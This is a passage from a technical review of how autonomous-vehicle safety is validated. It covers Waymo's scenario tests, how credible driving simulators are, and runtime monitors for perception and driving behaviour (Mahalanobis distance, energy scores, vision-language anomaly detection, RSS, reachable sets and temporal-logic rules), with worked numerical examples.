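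Kusano and colleagues describe the tests that preceded Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests included more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user did something surprising. Of these, 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest involved another vehicle. Most scenarios came from sensor data that Waymo recorded on a track, sometimes with the other road user's speed or position changed to make a collision more likely.

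Waymo concentrated on scenarios that could separate good drivers from slightly worse ones. If the model driver avoids a crash easily, or cannot avoid it at all, the comparison is of little use. To check the selection, engineers varied the model's response time and tested whether its failure rate changed by a statistically significant amount. If it didn't, they added scenarios.

They then compared the car and the model on two counts:

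- **Collisions**, leaving out those in which something hit the back of the car or the car was standing still.
- **Serious injury events**, meaning collisions in which the estimated chance of a serious injury reached a threshold. The threshold was 5% for crashes between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The car had to do at least as well as the model on both counts in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, across all vehicle scenarios, and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. This prevents good results in one kind of conflict from hiding bad results in another. Kusano and colleagues report that the car met the criteria.

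This evidence is useful, but it comes from a developer testing its own product. The paper gives no scores for the 35 groups, so outsiders can't tell whether the car passed easily or barely. Waymo also sets the model's response time, which determines how hard the model is to beat, although it chose a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists. The tests exclude sensor failures and conflicts that the car itself starts, which Waymo covers with other methods. They also exclude any second crash that follows when the car brakes or swerves.

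Waymo reported more detailed results for a much smaller test, which simulated 16 conflicts from real fatal crashes. Its system prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model driver prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two collisions is too small to show much by itself.

Whether software passes a fixed set of tests can depend on human judgement as well as on the score. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of Waymo's software had more collisions than the previous one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the car still met the criteria. That decision may well have been right.

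### How well simulators predict the road

All of these results come from simulation, so their value depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, tested this at the chipmaker NVIDIA with a neural reconstruction simulator. This kind of simulator learns a scene from recordings of a real drive and can show it from new angles if the simulated car takes a different path.

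Researchers compared 138 real drives through intersections and 75 along curvy roads with simulations of the same drives. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. For both measures, the correlation between the simulated and real drives was above 0.9.

With a correlation that high, simulations can make a small number of real drives more informative. Suppose the car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 10 metres in the real drives and 9.8 in simulations of those same drives. If hundreds of further simulations average 9.3, the real drives were probably easier than usual. The estimate of the average closest distance on real roads should therefore drop by about half a metre, to 9.5.

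Using this method, called control variates, Luo and colleagues got as much precision from the 138 intersection drives and 781 extra simulations as they would have from 807 real drives alone. The benefit depends heavily on the correlation between simulated and real results. With the same numbers of drives and simulations, a correlation of 0.9 would make each real drive worth about three, while 0.4 would make it worth only about 1.2. The method saved no real tests on a four-legged robot whose simulator had a correlation of just 0.07 with reality.

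The driving result is encouraging, but it concerns average behaviour in fairly ordinary driving. A simulator could accurately predict the average distance to other cars and still be wrong about the rare drives that end in a crash. Luo and colleagues say that measuring such extremes is also critical and that their method does not yet do it.

Learned world models are harder to check because they generate how a scene continues, including how other road users react to the car, so a test can move much further from the recordings. A world model could produce a convincing video of a pedestrian waiting at the kerb when a real pedestrian would have stepped out. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that generated sensor data are still synthetic even if the model learned from real recordings, and that using real-world content does not prove that the car would behave the same way on the road. A developer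 therefore needs to compare a world model with real drives too, especially for the rare events it is supposed to generate.

### Checking a simulator's credibility

A simulator that is easier than reality hides real failures and so creates false confidence. One that is harder than reality, or unrealistic in some other way, produces failures that never occur on the road, and engineers waste time fixing them. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver assistance system.

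The comparison with reality can cover four things, shown here for the lane closed by roadworks:

- **Sensing:** does the perception software detect simulated cones at the same distance as real ones?
- **Vehicle dynamics:** does the simulated car take as long to stop on a wet road?
- **Driving behaviour:** does it change lanes at the same point?
- **Safety outcome:** does it enter the closed lane in the same cases?

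A simulation may match reality in one of these areas but not in the others. Simulated cones might look slightly wrong to a person without affecting how the car behaves, or look perfect but reflect lidar differently from real cones. Only 61 of the 235 studies in the review reported measurements from more than one of these areas.

Before each new driverless service, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a track with the same software. Mannequins stand in for pedestrians and cyclists, and the car carries on even if it hits one. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track runs and if, in most runs, the simulated car is at least as far along as the real one at the same moment. A simulated car that is further ahead has usually braked later, so the simulator tends to overstate the risk of a collision rather than understate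 it.

This check is sensible but has some gaps. Because the first criterion compares totals, a collision that happened on the track but not in the simulator could be offset by a false one elsewhere. The 70 scenarios also involve only soft targets, so they don't test the simulation of fast conflicts between vehicles. Even if simulator and track agreed on all 70, the 3/*n* rule would still allow for disagreement in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

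Two other details of Waymo's simulator affect how far its results can be trusted. The simulator does not run in real time, so engineers add a delay for each software module, equal to the module's 95th-percentile running time on the road. This delay is long enough for most moments but too short for the slowest 5%. Results also vary slightly between runs of the same software. When Waymo repeated the whole evaluation about ten times, the number of collisions in a group of scenarios typically changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios. In a group of 400, that is 6 collisions, so a difference of 3 between two software versions could easily be due to chance.

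The new UN regulation requires simulators and other virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, UN News reports. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Assessors will therefore have to judge whether the simulator was good enough for each claim in the safety case that depends on it.

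### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement occurs when automated driving stops and the safety driver takes over. The number of disengagements per mile is easy to calculate, but it is an unreliable way to rank developers because it depends on how cautious the drivers are and how difficult the roads are, as well as on how good the system is.

Suppose one developer's safety drivers take over 10 times in 100,000 miles, and 5 of those takeovers prevent a collision. Another developer tells its drivers to step in whenever they are in doubt, and over the same distance they take over 100 times and prevent 1 collision. The first developer has a tenth as many disengagements, but its system is five times as likely to cause a collision if left alone. Ranking developers by disengagements would also give them a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the tests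 more dangerous.

A better question is what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated this for Waymo's test drives and reported the predicted collisions alongside the real ones. These predictions depend on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. If the simulated cyclist rides straight on when a real one would have swerved, the simulation predicts a collision that would never have happened, and if the cyclist swerves too readily, it misses a collision that the safety driver prevented.

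## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer's cars will eventually encounter something that no test covered, however many scenarios it tests. The perception network will still produce an output, which may look just like a correct one. Anomaly detection is meant to catch these cases by scoring how far an input, or the network's response to it, departs from what engineers would expect. If the score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

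*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) divides such monitors into three groups, according to whether they use the network's input, internal signals or output. All three kinds run alongside the network without changing it, so a developer can add one without retraining.

Suppose a sofa falls off a van in front of a robotaxi. The car's detector learned to recognise only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so it has no correct label for a sofa.

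### Monitoring the input

The simplest input monitors measure a few properties of the whole image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a runway detector. The monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges, and flags any image in which one of these is extreme compared with the training images. Fog or a dirty lens would change these properties, but the sofa would hardly affect them. Each check also adds false alarms. If each flags a different 1% of familiar images, four checks flag 4%.

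Reconstruction error is a more detailed measure that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train the autoencoder on ordinary street scenes, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

A small object may barely change that average. Suppose the usual error is 0.0100 per pixel, and the distant sofa fills 40 by 40 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. Even if the error on the sofa is 0.5, the average rises only to 0.0104, an increase that is easily lost in normal variation. Scoring small patches separately helps, but each patch adds another chance of a false alarm.

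An autoencoder can also miss objects that look ordinary but cause trouble. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues tested one on a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. The autoencoder flagged 24% of scenes with a harmless extra object and only 51% of scenes with an object that resembled a block or bowl. The look-alikes disrupted the robot more, and their resemblance to familiar objects also made them harder to detect.

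### Monitoring internal signals

Before a network produces its output, it turns an image into lists of numbers called features. Similar images usually produce similar features, so a monitor can compare the features of a new image with those of the training images.

A box monitor records the smallest and largest value of each feature during training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. This is fast, but it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range. The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account:

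D = √[(f − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the list of features for the new image, μ is their average over the training images, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.

Suppose there are only two features. Each has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. If *a* and *b* are the differences from the average, the formula becomes D² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36. Now take two new images:

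- **Features 7 and 7:** *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, so D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, and D = 2.1.
- **Features 7 and 3:** *a* = 2 and *b* = −2, so D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, and D = 6.3.

Both images are the same straight-line distance from the average, and both would pass a box monitor with a range of 2 to 8. But the second breaks the usual pattern, so its Mahalanobis distance is three times as large. If the features follow a normal distribution, 99% of familiar images have a Mahalanobis distance below about 3, so a threshold of 3 would flag only the second image.

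The method works badly when the training images don't form a single cluster. Day and night images might form two clusters, with the average in the empty space between them. An image that landed there would get a low score even though nothing in the training data resembled it. Calculating a separate average for each class reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the problem by comparing the new image with individual training examples:

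d = minᵢ ‖f − fᵢ‖

This is the distance to the closest stored example, fᵢ. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use a version based on the angle between the lists of features:

s = −maxᵢ (fᵢ · f) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖f‖)

The score is −1 if the new features point in the same direction as a stored example, and it rises as the directions diverge. Storing and searching the examples takes memory and time. A single odd training example can also make similar odd inputs look familiar, so engineers often use several of the nearest examples instead of one.

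The choice of features can matter more than the choice of formula. Sinha and colleagues got similar results when they applied several scores, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, to written descriptions of scenes. In simulated driving, a nearest-neighbour monitor using image features detected 86% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5%, but some of its stored examples came from the same routes as the anomalies. With examples only from other routes, the false alarm rate rose to 57%, because the monitor also flagged streets that merely looked new.

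Monitoring internal signals fails if the network gives the sofa the same features as a car, because there is nothing unusual to measure. Performance also depends on which layer the features come from. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor for lidar detectors that was better at finding objects the detector had missed when it used the network's early layers than when it used the last one.

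### Monitoring the output

A classifier's last layer gives each class *k* a raw score, zₖ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The monitor raises an alarm when this value is low. This method takes little computation and needs only the network's output, but the probabilities cover only the classes the network knows. If those are car, cyclist and pedestrian, the network has to divide 100% among them, and it may give nearly all of it to "car" even when the object is none of these.

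The energy score uses the raw scores directly:

E = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A higher energy means that the scores are lower overall and the input is more suspicious. With these illustrative scores, it separates two cases that look identical after softmax:

| Object | Car score | Cyclist score | Pedestrian score | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real car | 10 | 4 | 3 | 99.7% | −10.0 |
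| The sofa | 4 | −2 | −3 | 99.7% | −4.0 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same in both rows. Energy also depends on how large the scores are. But energy also fails if the sofa gets a high score for "car". If an object detector misses the sofa, there is no output to score.

Ensemble disagreement is how much the answers of several networks differ. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian as 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.58, the same as if all five had answered 0.58, but the wide spread shows that they disagree. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, though the repeated runs still take time.

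Networks trained on the same data can share blind spots and give the same wrong answer. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) therefore compared two models that learned the same task in different ways. On real driving data, disagreements between the models revealed failures, most often in situations that seemed normal.

### Finding unknown objects on the road

Researchers compare detectors of unknown objects on shared sets of road images, such as SegmentMeIfYouCan, Fishyscapes and RoadAnomaly. The detector gives each pixel an anomaly score. The target is typically an object outside the detector's training classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images with no class for dogs.

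Two measures are common. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over many thresholds, and a perfect score is 100. The other measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that classic methods such as maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance score below 15 out of 100 on SegmentMeIfYouCan's general anomalies and below 12 on its road obstacles. The measure combines finding the anomalies with avoiding false alarms. The paper's method, which links image features to language, improved average precision on the general anomalies by 6.4 points over the detector it builds on.

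Newer methods do far better. The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached an average precision of 92.8 on the general anomalies and wrongly flagged 2.9% of ordinary pixels. It did about as well there as an earlier method, Maskomaly, and beat it by 4.7 points of average precision on small road obstacles. The newer method needs no retraining or sample anomalies. Methods that train on sample anomalies still get the best overall results, but they may work less well on objects unlike those samples.

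In a 1920 by 1080 image, even 2.9% of the pixels is about 60,000. Software can filter out scattered specks, but if the pixels form one patch on the road, the car may brake for a shadow. Pixel counts also give more weight to large, close objects, although the car has more time to react to objects while they are still distant and look small. A high anomaly score also doesn't show whether an object is a brick or a plastic bag.

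### When ordinary things combine in an odd way

Elhafsi and colleagues use the term "semantic anomaly" for an odd combination of familiar things, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights. A detector that labels the lights as traffic lights is correct, but a car that obeys them could stop on a motorway. The researchers cite a real case in which such a load led a Tesla's driver assistance to disengage.

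*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) defines a semantic anomaly more formally. Let R(oᵢ, oⱼ) be the relationship between two objects in the scene, and let C be the set of relationships that normally occur in traffic. The scene is anomalous if R(oᵢ, oⱼ) is outside C for at least one pair. For example, "traffic light carried on lorry" is outside C. Nobody can list everything in C, so researchers use language models, which have learned much about what is normal from their training text.

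Elhafsi and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. An object detector described the scene in words twice a second, and a language model judged whether anything in it might confuse the car. The tests included 50 anomalies, such as traffic lights on a truck, stop signs on billboards and an elephant in the next lane. The researchers compared the language model with a Mahalanobis monitor and with SCOD, which estimates the object detector's uncertainty. They also tested whether each monitor could identify the object detector's mistakes.

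| Monitor | Odd scenes detected | False alarm rate for odd scenes | Detector mistakes caught | False alarm rate for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The language model was by far the best at spotting odd scenes, but both it and the Mahalanobis monitor were worse at catching the detector's mistakes than random alarms would have been at the same false alarm rate. The language model had only the detector's description of the scene, so it couldn't detect when that description was wrong. With perfect descriptions, it detected all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

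The 92% is also somewhat inflated, because a single alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. With two checks a second, a false alarm rate of 22% means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds, which is too often for passengers to tolerate if the car brakes each time.

Newer monitors use vision-language models, which work directly from images or video. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, tested one on 235 computer-generated clips. The scenes included traffic signals carried as cargo and stop signs printed on clothing or advertisements. The car responded sensibly in 125 clips and wrongly in 110. The monitor worked in two steps:

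1. The model received 2.5 seconds of video from before the car's decisive action and predicted whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait.
2. It then received a short description of what the car did and checked whether this matched the prediction.

For the lorry, the model should predict that the car continues, so stopping counts as an anomaly. The monitor detected 77% of the wrong responses, with a false alarm rate of 12%. A simpler version that judged the video in one step detected 54%, with a false alarm rate of 7%.

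The average doesn't show that the monitor was worse at catching the kind of error that is usually more dangerous. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Adejumo and colleagues also chose part of the model's instructions from more than 30 wordings by testing them on the same clips, so the results on new scenes may well be worse.

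The monitor was also far too slow to use while driving. In the same variant, the median delay was 46.9 seconds on a data-centre chip, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 650 metres. Even an instant result would come too late to prevent an error, because the monitor checks what the car has already done. It would have to check the planned path instead, which the researchers have not yet tested. For now, the method is better suited to reviewing recorded drives.

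Smaller models are faster. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested one that took about half a second per check. On clips from hazard-perception tests for learner drivers, it detected 51 of 66 hazardous moments (77%) but also flagged 84 of 180 normal ones (47%). A heavily compressed version detected only 7 of the 66. Its overall accuracy was still higher (69% compared with 60%) because it raised fewer false alarms, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a monitor.

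Training a small model for the task seems to help. Brusnicki and colleagues trained one on real road images, and it detected 90.8% of anomalies with an accuracy of 93.8%. If half the test images were anomalous, the false alarm rate was only about 3%. A larger AI model drafted the labels and people corrected them, so the score may partly reflect agreement with that model. The test also used still images, which can't show how a scene develops.

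Sinha and colleagues combine a fast monitor with a slow one. The fast monitor took about 0.05 seconds to detect objects and compute the features of the scene description on a small onboard computer, so it could run continuously. The slow monitor, a large language model, ran only when the fast one flagged something as unfamiliar, and it assessed whether the anomaly was dangerous. GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average and a smaller model about 3, so the vehicle has to keep a safe fallback available while it waits. Running the slow monitor only on flagged inputs saves computing, but it never checks anything that the fast monitor passes.

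### Unfamiliar inputs are not always errors

Most of these scores are based on the assumption that networks do well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that networks often do badly on familiar inputs and well on unfamiliar ones.

In one experiment, an image classifier got 93.7% of ordinary test images right. Brightening the images in three steps lowered its accuracy to 80.4%, then 55.2% and finally 37.9%. There is no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar. If a monitor flagged every image at the first step, about four out of five flagged images would be ones the classifier had got right.

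Familiar inputs cause errors too. The same classifier mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. Hodge and colleagues describe the same kind of error in a detector that fails to learn a traffic sign despite adequate training data. Bogdoll found that most failures came in seemingly normal situations, which suggests that such errors matter on real roads as well.

To measure the problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. They tested it with two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which the network could not label correctly, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed even more when the images were altered versions of familiar ones or were designed to fool the network.

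The gap could be much larger on the road, where unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a network mislabels 6% of familiar images, and 1 image in 1,000 shows a new kind of object. Per 1,000 images, it would make about 60 errors on familiar images and 1 on the new object. A perfect novelty detector would catch only that one, which is less than 2% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that monitors should be judged on how many of the network's errors they catch and how many correct answers they reject. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same definition of a good monitor. The choice of measure can change which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and a box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images.

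Judging monitors this way also suggests how to improve them. When the researchers set the box monitor's limits without the training images that the network had mislabelled, the monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and 68% of its alarms were still justified.

Engineers can count only the errors in their test data, and the errors that occur in service may be different, so novelty still matters when they choose what to test. Ferreira and colleagues, who also think monitors should be judged on errors, point out that a monitor may catch errors from one cause and miss those from another. Developers should therefore test each monitor separately on new objects, bad weather, sensor faults and any other threat that the safety analysis identifies.

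Dario and colleagues would treat novelty detection as a separate task only for monitors that use the input alone. They would judge monitors that use internal signals or outputs on how well they detect errors, because an alarm from one of these could mean either that the input is strange or that the network has misread an ordinary one. With this separation, engineers know to look at the data first when an input monitor raises an alarm.

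It is better to judge monitors by whether they catch errors than by whether they catch unfamiliar inputs, since an unfamiliar input that the car handles correctly harms nobody. But the errors that matter are the whole car's, not just one network's. When a lorry carries traffic lights, the detector labels them correctly, so engineers who count only the detector's mistakes will overlook the benefit of a monitor that prevents the car from stopping for those lights.

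## Checking the vehicle's behaviour while it drives

To keep a car from stopping for the traffic lights on the back of a lorry, a monitor has to check what the whole car is doing or planning to do. The simplest monitors apply fixed rules about distance, speed and traffic law. Others learn from examples what tends to come before a crash.

### Time to collision

Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres behind another travelling at 14, the gap closes at 6 metres per second and the time to collision is 5 seconds. A monitor can raise an alarm when the time to collision falls below a threshold, such as 2 seconds.

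The calculation needs an assumption about what each road user will do next. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of driving tests with 19 formal rules, assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity but that pedestrians and cyclists stop suddenly. The second assumption is cautious when someone is halfway across the car's lane, but it doesn't account for someone about to step off the kerb.

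Constant velocity is a poor assumption when one car follows another. Suppose both travel at 20 metres per second, 10 metres apart. At constant velocity the gap never closes, so the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car will hit it within 1.6 seconds unless it reacts.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) deals with this case by assuming that the front car could brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car cannot always avoid a crash, because others can drive into it, so the RSS rules aim to ensure that it never causes one.

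For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared:

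1. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates throughout its response time. It covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then brakes to a stop in 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres.
3. The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

Below that distance, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within the response time and continue until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which does this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule, including a version for cars that are approaching each other.

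The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, treats b as the rate of comfortable braking. If the rear car may brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls from 40 metres to 22. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would rise to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such extreme caution would block normal traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. Other drivers may move into even a 40-metre gap, and each one who does makes the distance unsafe again.

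### Reachable sets

A road user's reachable set contains every state, such as a position and speed, that the road user could reach within a given time. If the car's set overlaps with a pedestrian's, a collision is possible.

Calculating the exact set of states a vehicle could reach takes too long while it is driving. The algorithm in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) therefore returns a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. This larger set can lead to reports of danger where there is none, so the algorithm refines it for as long as time allows.

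The sets also grow quickly as the monitor looks further ahead. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner that always keeps a verified emergency manoeuvre ready and has to look ahead to the end of that manoeuvre. At 50 km/h, a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes 3.5 seconds, and a pedestrian who moves at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 7 metres by then. A gentler stop at 2 metres per second squared takes twice as long, and the radius grows to 14 metres. The car would then have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement, so the planner used 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

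Software can also use reachable sets to check a decision before the car acts on it. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a system in which a large language model proposes a ranked list of driving actions. For each action, the software calculates which states the car could reach while following traffic rules and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users. An empty set proves that the car cannot carry out the action safely and lawfully. If the set is not empty, a planner still has to find an actual path, because the software has again enlarged the set and it may include states the car cannot reach. If every action fails, the car follows a fail-safe plan. Lin and colleagues stress that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts other traffic.

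### Traffic rules as formulas

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about how measured values change over time, such as "the speed must always be below 90 km/h" or "the car must stop within three seconds". A rule's robustness value measures how far the car is from breaking it. If the car's highest speed is 85 km/h, the robustness of the 90 km/h rule is 90 − 85 = 5. If the value is zero or below, the car has broken the rule.

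Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, use robustness to check the planned path of Baidu's Apollo system against Chinese traffic law. In one of their examples, the car is approaching a traffic light that is about to change. The red-light rule applies within 2 metres of the stop line, so the robustness is the remaining distance minus 2 until the car breaks the rule:

| Time in the plan | Predicted light | Distance to the stop line | Robustness so far |
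|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Green | 44.0 m | 42.0 |
| 2 seconds | Amber | 30.7 m | 28.7 |
| 4 seconds | Amber | 19.2 m | 17.2 |
| 6 seconds | Amber | 8.2 m | 6.2 |
| 8 seconds | Red | 0.75 m past it | 0 |

With a threshold of 10, the monitor identifies the six-second point as the first problem. It has the whole plan in advance, so it can act well before the car reaches the line. It moves the car's planned position at six seconds back by 7.7 metres, which raises the robustness at that point to 13.9.

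When a formula joins several conditions with "and", its robustness is the lowest of their robustness values. This can mean comparing values in different units, so 5 km/h below a speed limit counts the same as 5 metres from a stop line. Engineers therefore have to scale the values or set separate thresholds.

How a score combines violations over time can also change which car is judged worse. Suppose one car passes a cyclist 1 metre too close for one time step, while another stays 0.3 metres too close for ten. The first is worse if the score counts only the largest violation (1 against 0.3), but the second is worse if the score adds them all up (3 against 1). Chang and colleagues found that this choice can also change which path scores better under rules on the distance between vehicles.

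Some rules leave the car with no good option unless it plans ahead. At 50 km/h, a car covers 42 metres during a three-second amber light. If the junction is 15 metres across, the car must be within 27 metres of the stop line when the light turns amber to clear it in time. Braking at 3 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, the car needs 39 metres to stop. Between 27 and 39 metres from the line, in what engineers call the dilemma zone, it can neither clear the junction nor stop gently.

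Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, built a temporal-logic monitor for a car's behaviour at traffic lights. In simulation, the monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds, and the car broke no traffic-light rules at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. Within 25 metres of the lights, however, the system had trouble telling the relevant signal from its neighbours, and a monitor that applies the rule correctly can still be wrong if it uses the wrong light.

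### Leaving the design domain

A car can obey all these rules while driving in fog thicker than its engineers planned for. According to Aniculaesei and Elhajji, safety at Level 3 and above requires the system to monitor its surroundings continuously and to trigger a fallback if they no longer match its design domain.

Fog is hard to check for because it impairs the sensors that have to detect it. Instead of treating fog as simply inside or outside the domain, a monitor can calculate how fast the car may safely go. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, derive this limit:

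v = √[(aL)² + 2aD] − aL

Here a is the car's braking rate, L is the computing delay, and D is the distance at which the car is sure to detect an obstacle, minus a safety margin. The simulated car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.01 seconds, and its speed limit is 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h), which corresponds to a D of about 21 metres. If fog reduced D to 10 metres, the limit would fall to about 12 metres per second. With D at 21 metres, a delay of half a second would lower the limit to about 14 metres per second.

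None of these checks would catch a rare traffic sign that the training data barely covered. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes a "situation monitor", which checks whether the current situation matches those the developers considered.

### Comparing sensors and modules

A second monitor in the same design compares the objects that the camera and lidar software report. It calculates a zone around the car from the car's speed and steering angle, and at least two kinds of sensor must consistently detect every object in that zone. If the camera places a cyclist 18 metres ahead and the lidar places her at 18.4, the two detections are consistent, but the monitor raises an alarm if only one sensor detects her.

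Engineers have to allow for small differences between readings, because at 50 km/h two accurate readings taken a tenth of a second apart can differ by 1.4 metres. Aslam and colleagues set their tolerances by experiment, but they tested the monitor only on a model car in a laboratory.

The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and it misses any error that both sensors share. Checks over time can help with some of these problems. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm if a cyclist the car has tracked for two seconds disappears while in open view. Aniculaesei and Elhajji describe earlier work that applies temporal logic to perception in this way, and another framework that combines many such checks to diagnose faults.

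### Learning what comes before a crash

Engineers can't write a rule for every combination of signals that might lead to a crash. Cheng and colleagues' monitor, EvoEye, learns these combinations from simulated drives. The signals it uses are the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands, each from a different module.

A small neural network converts each module's signals into a list of numbers and combines the four lists. It does this for the ten most recent time steps and produces a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. The training labels come from the simulator, which records whether and when the car crashed.

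The researchers tested the monitor on Apollo in the CARLA driving simulator. They kept Apollo's own perception software running, so the monitor had to cope with its errors. One set of 100 test drives involved vehicles cutting in on a highway, and 25 ended in a collision. Another set of 177 took place at a junction without protected turns, and 92 ended in a collision. The comparison included SelfOracle, which measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the camera image. The table shows the share of dangerous moments, meaning those in the last three seconds before a collision, that each monitor detected:

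| Monitor | Highway, 5% false alarm rate | Highway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| EvoEye | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |

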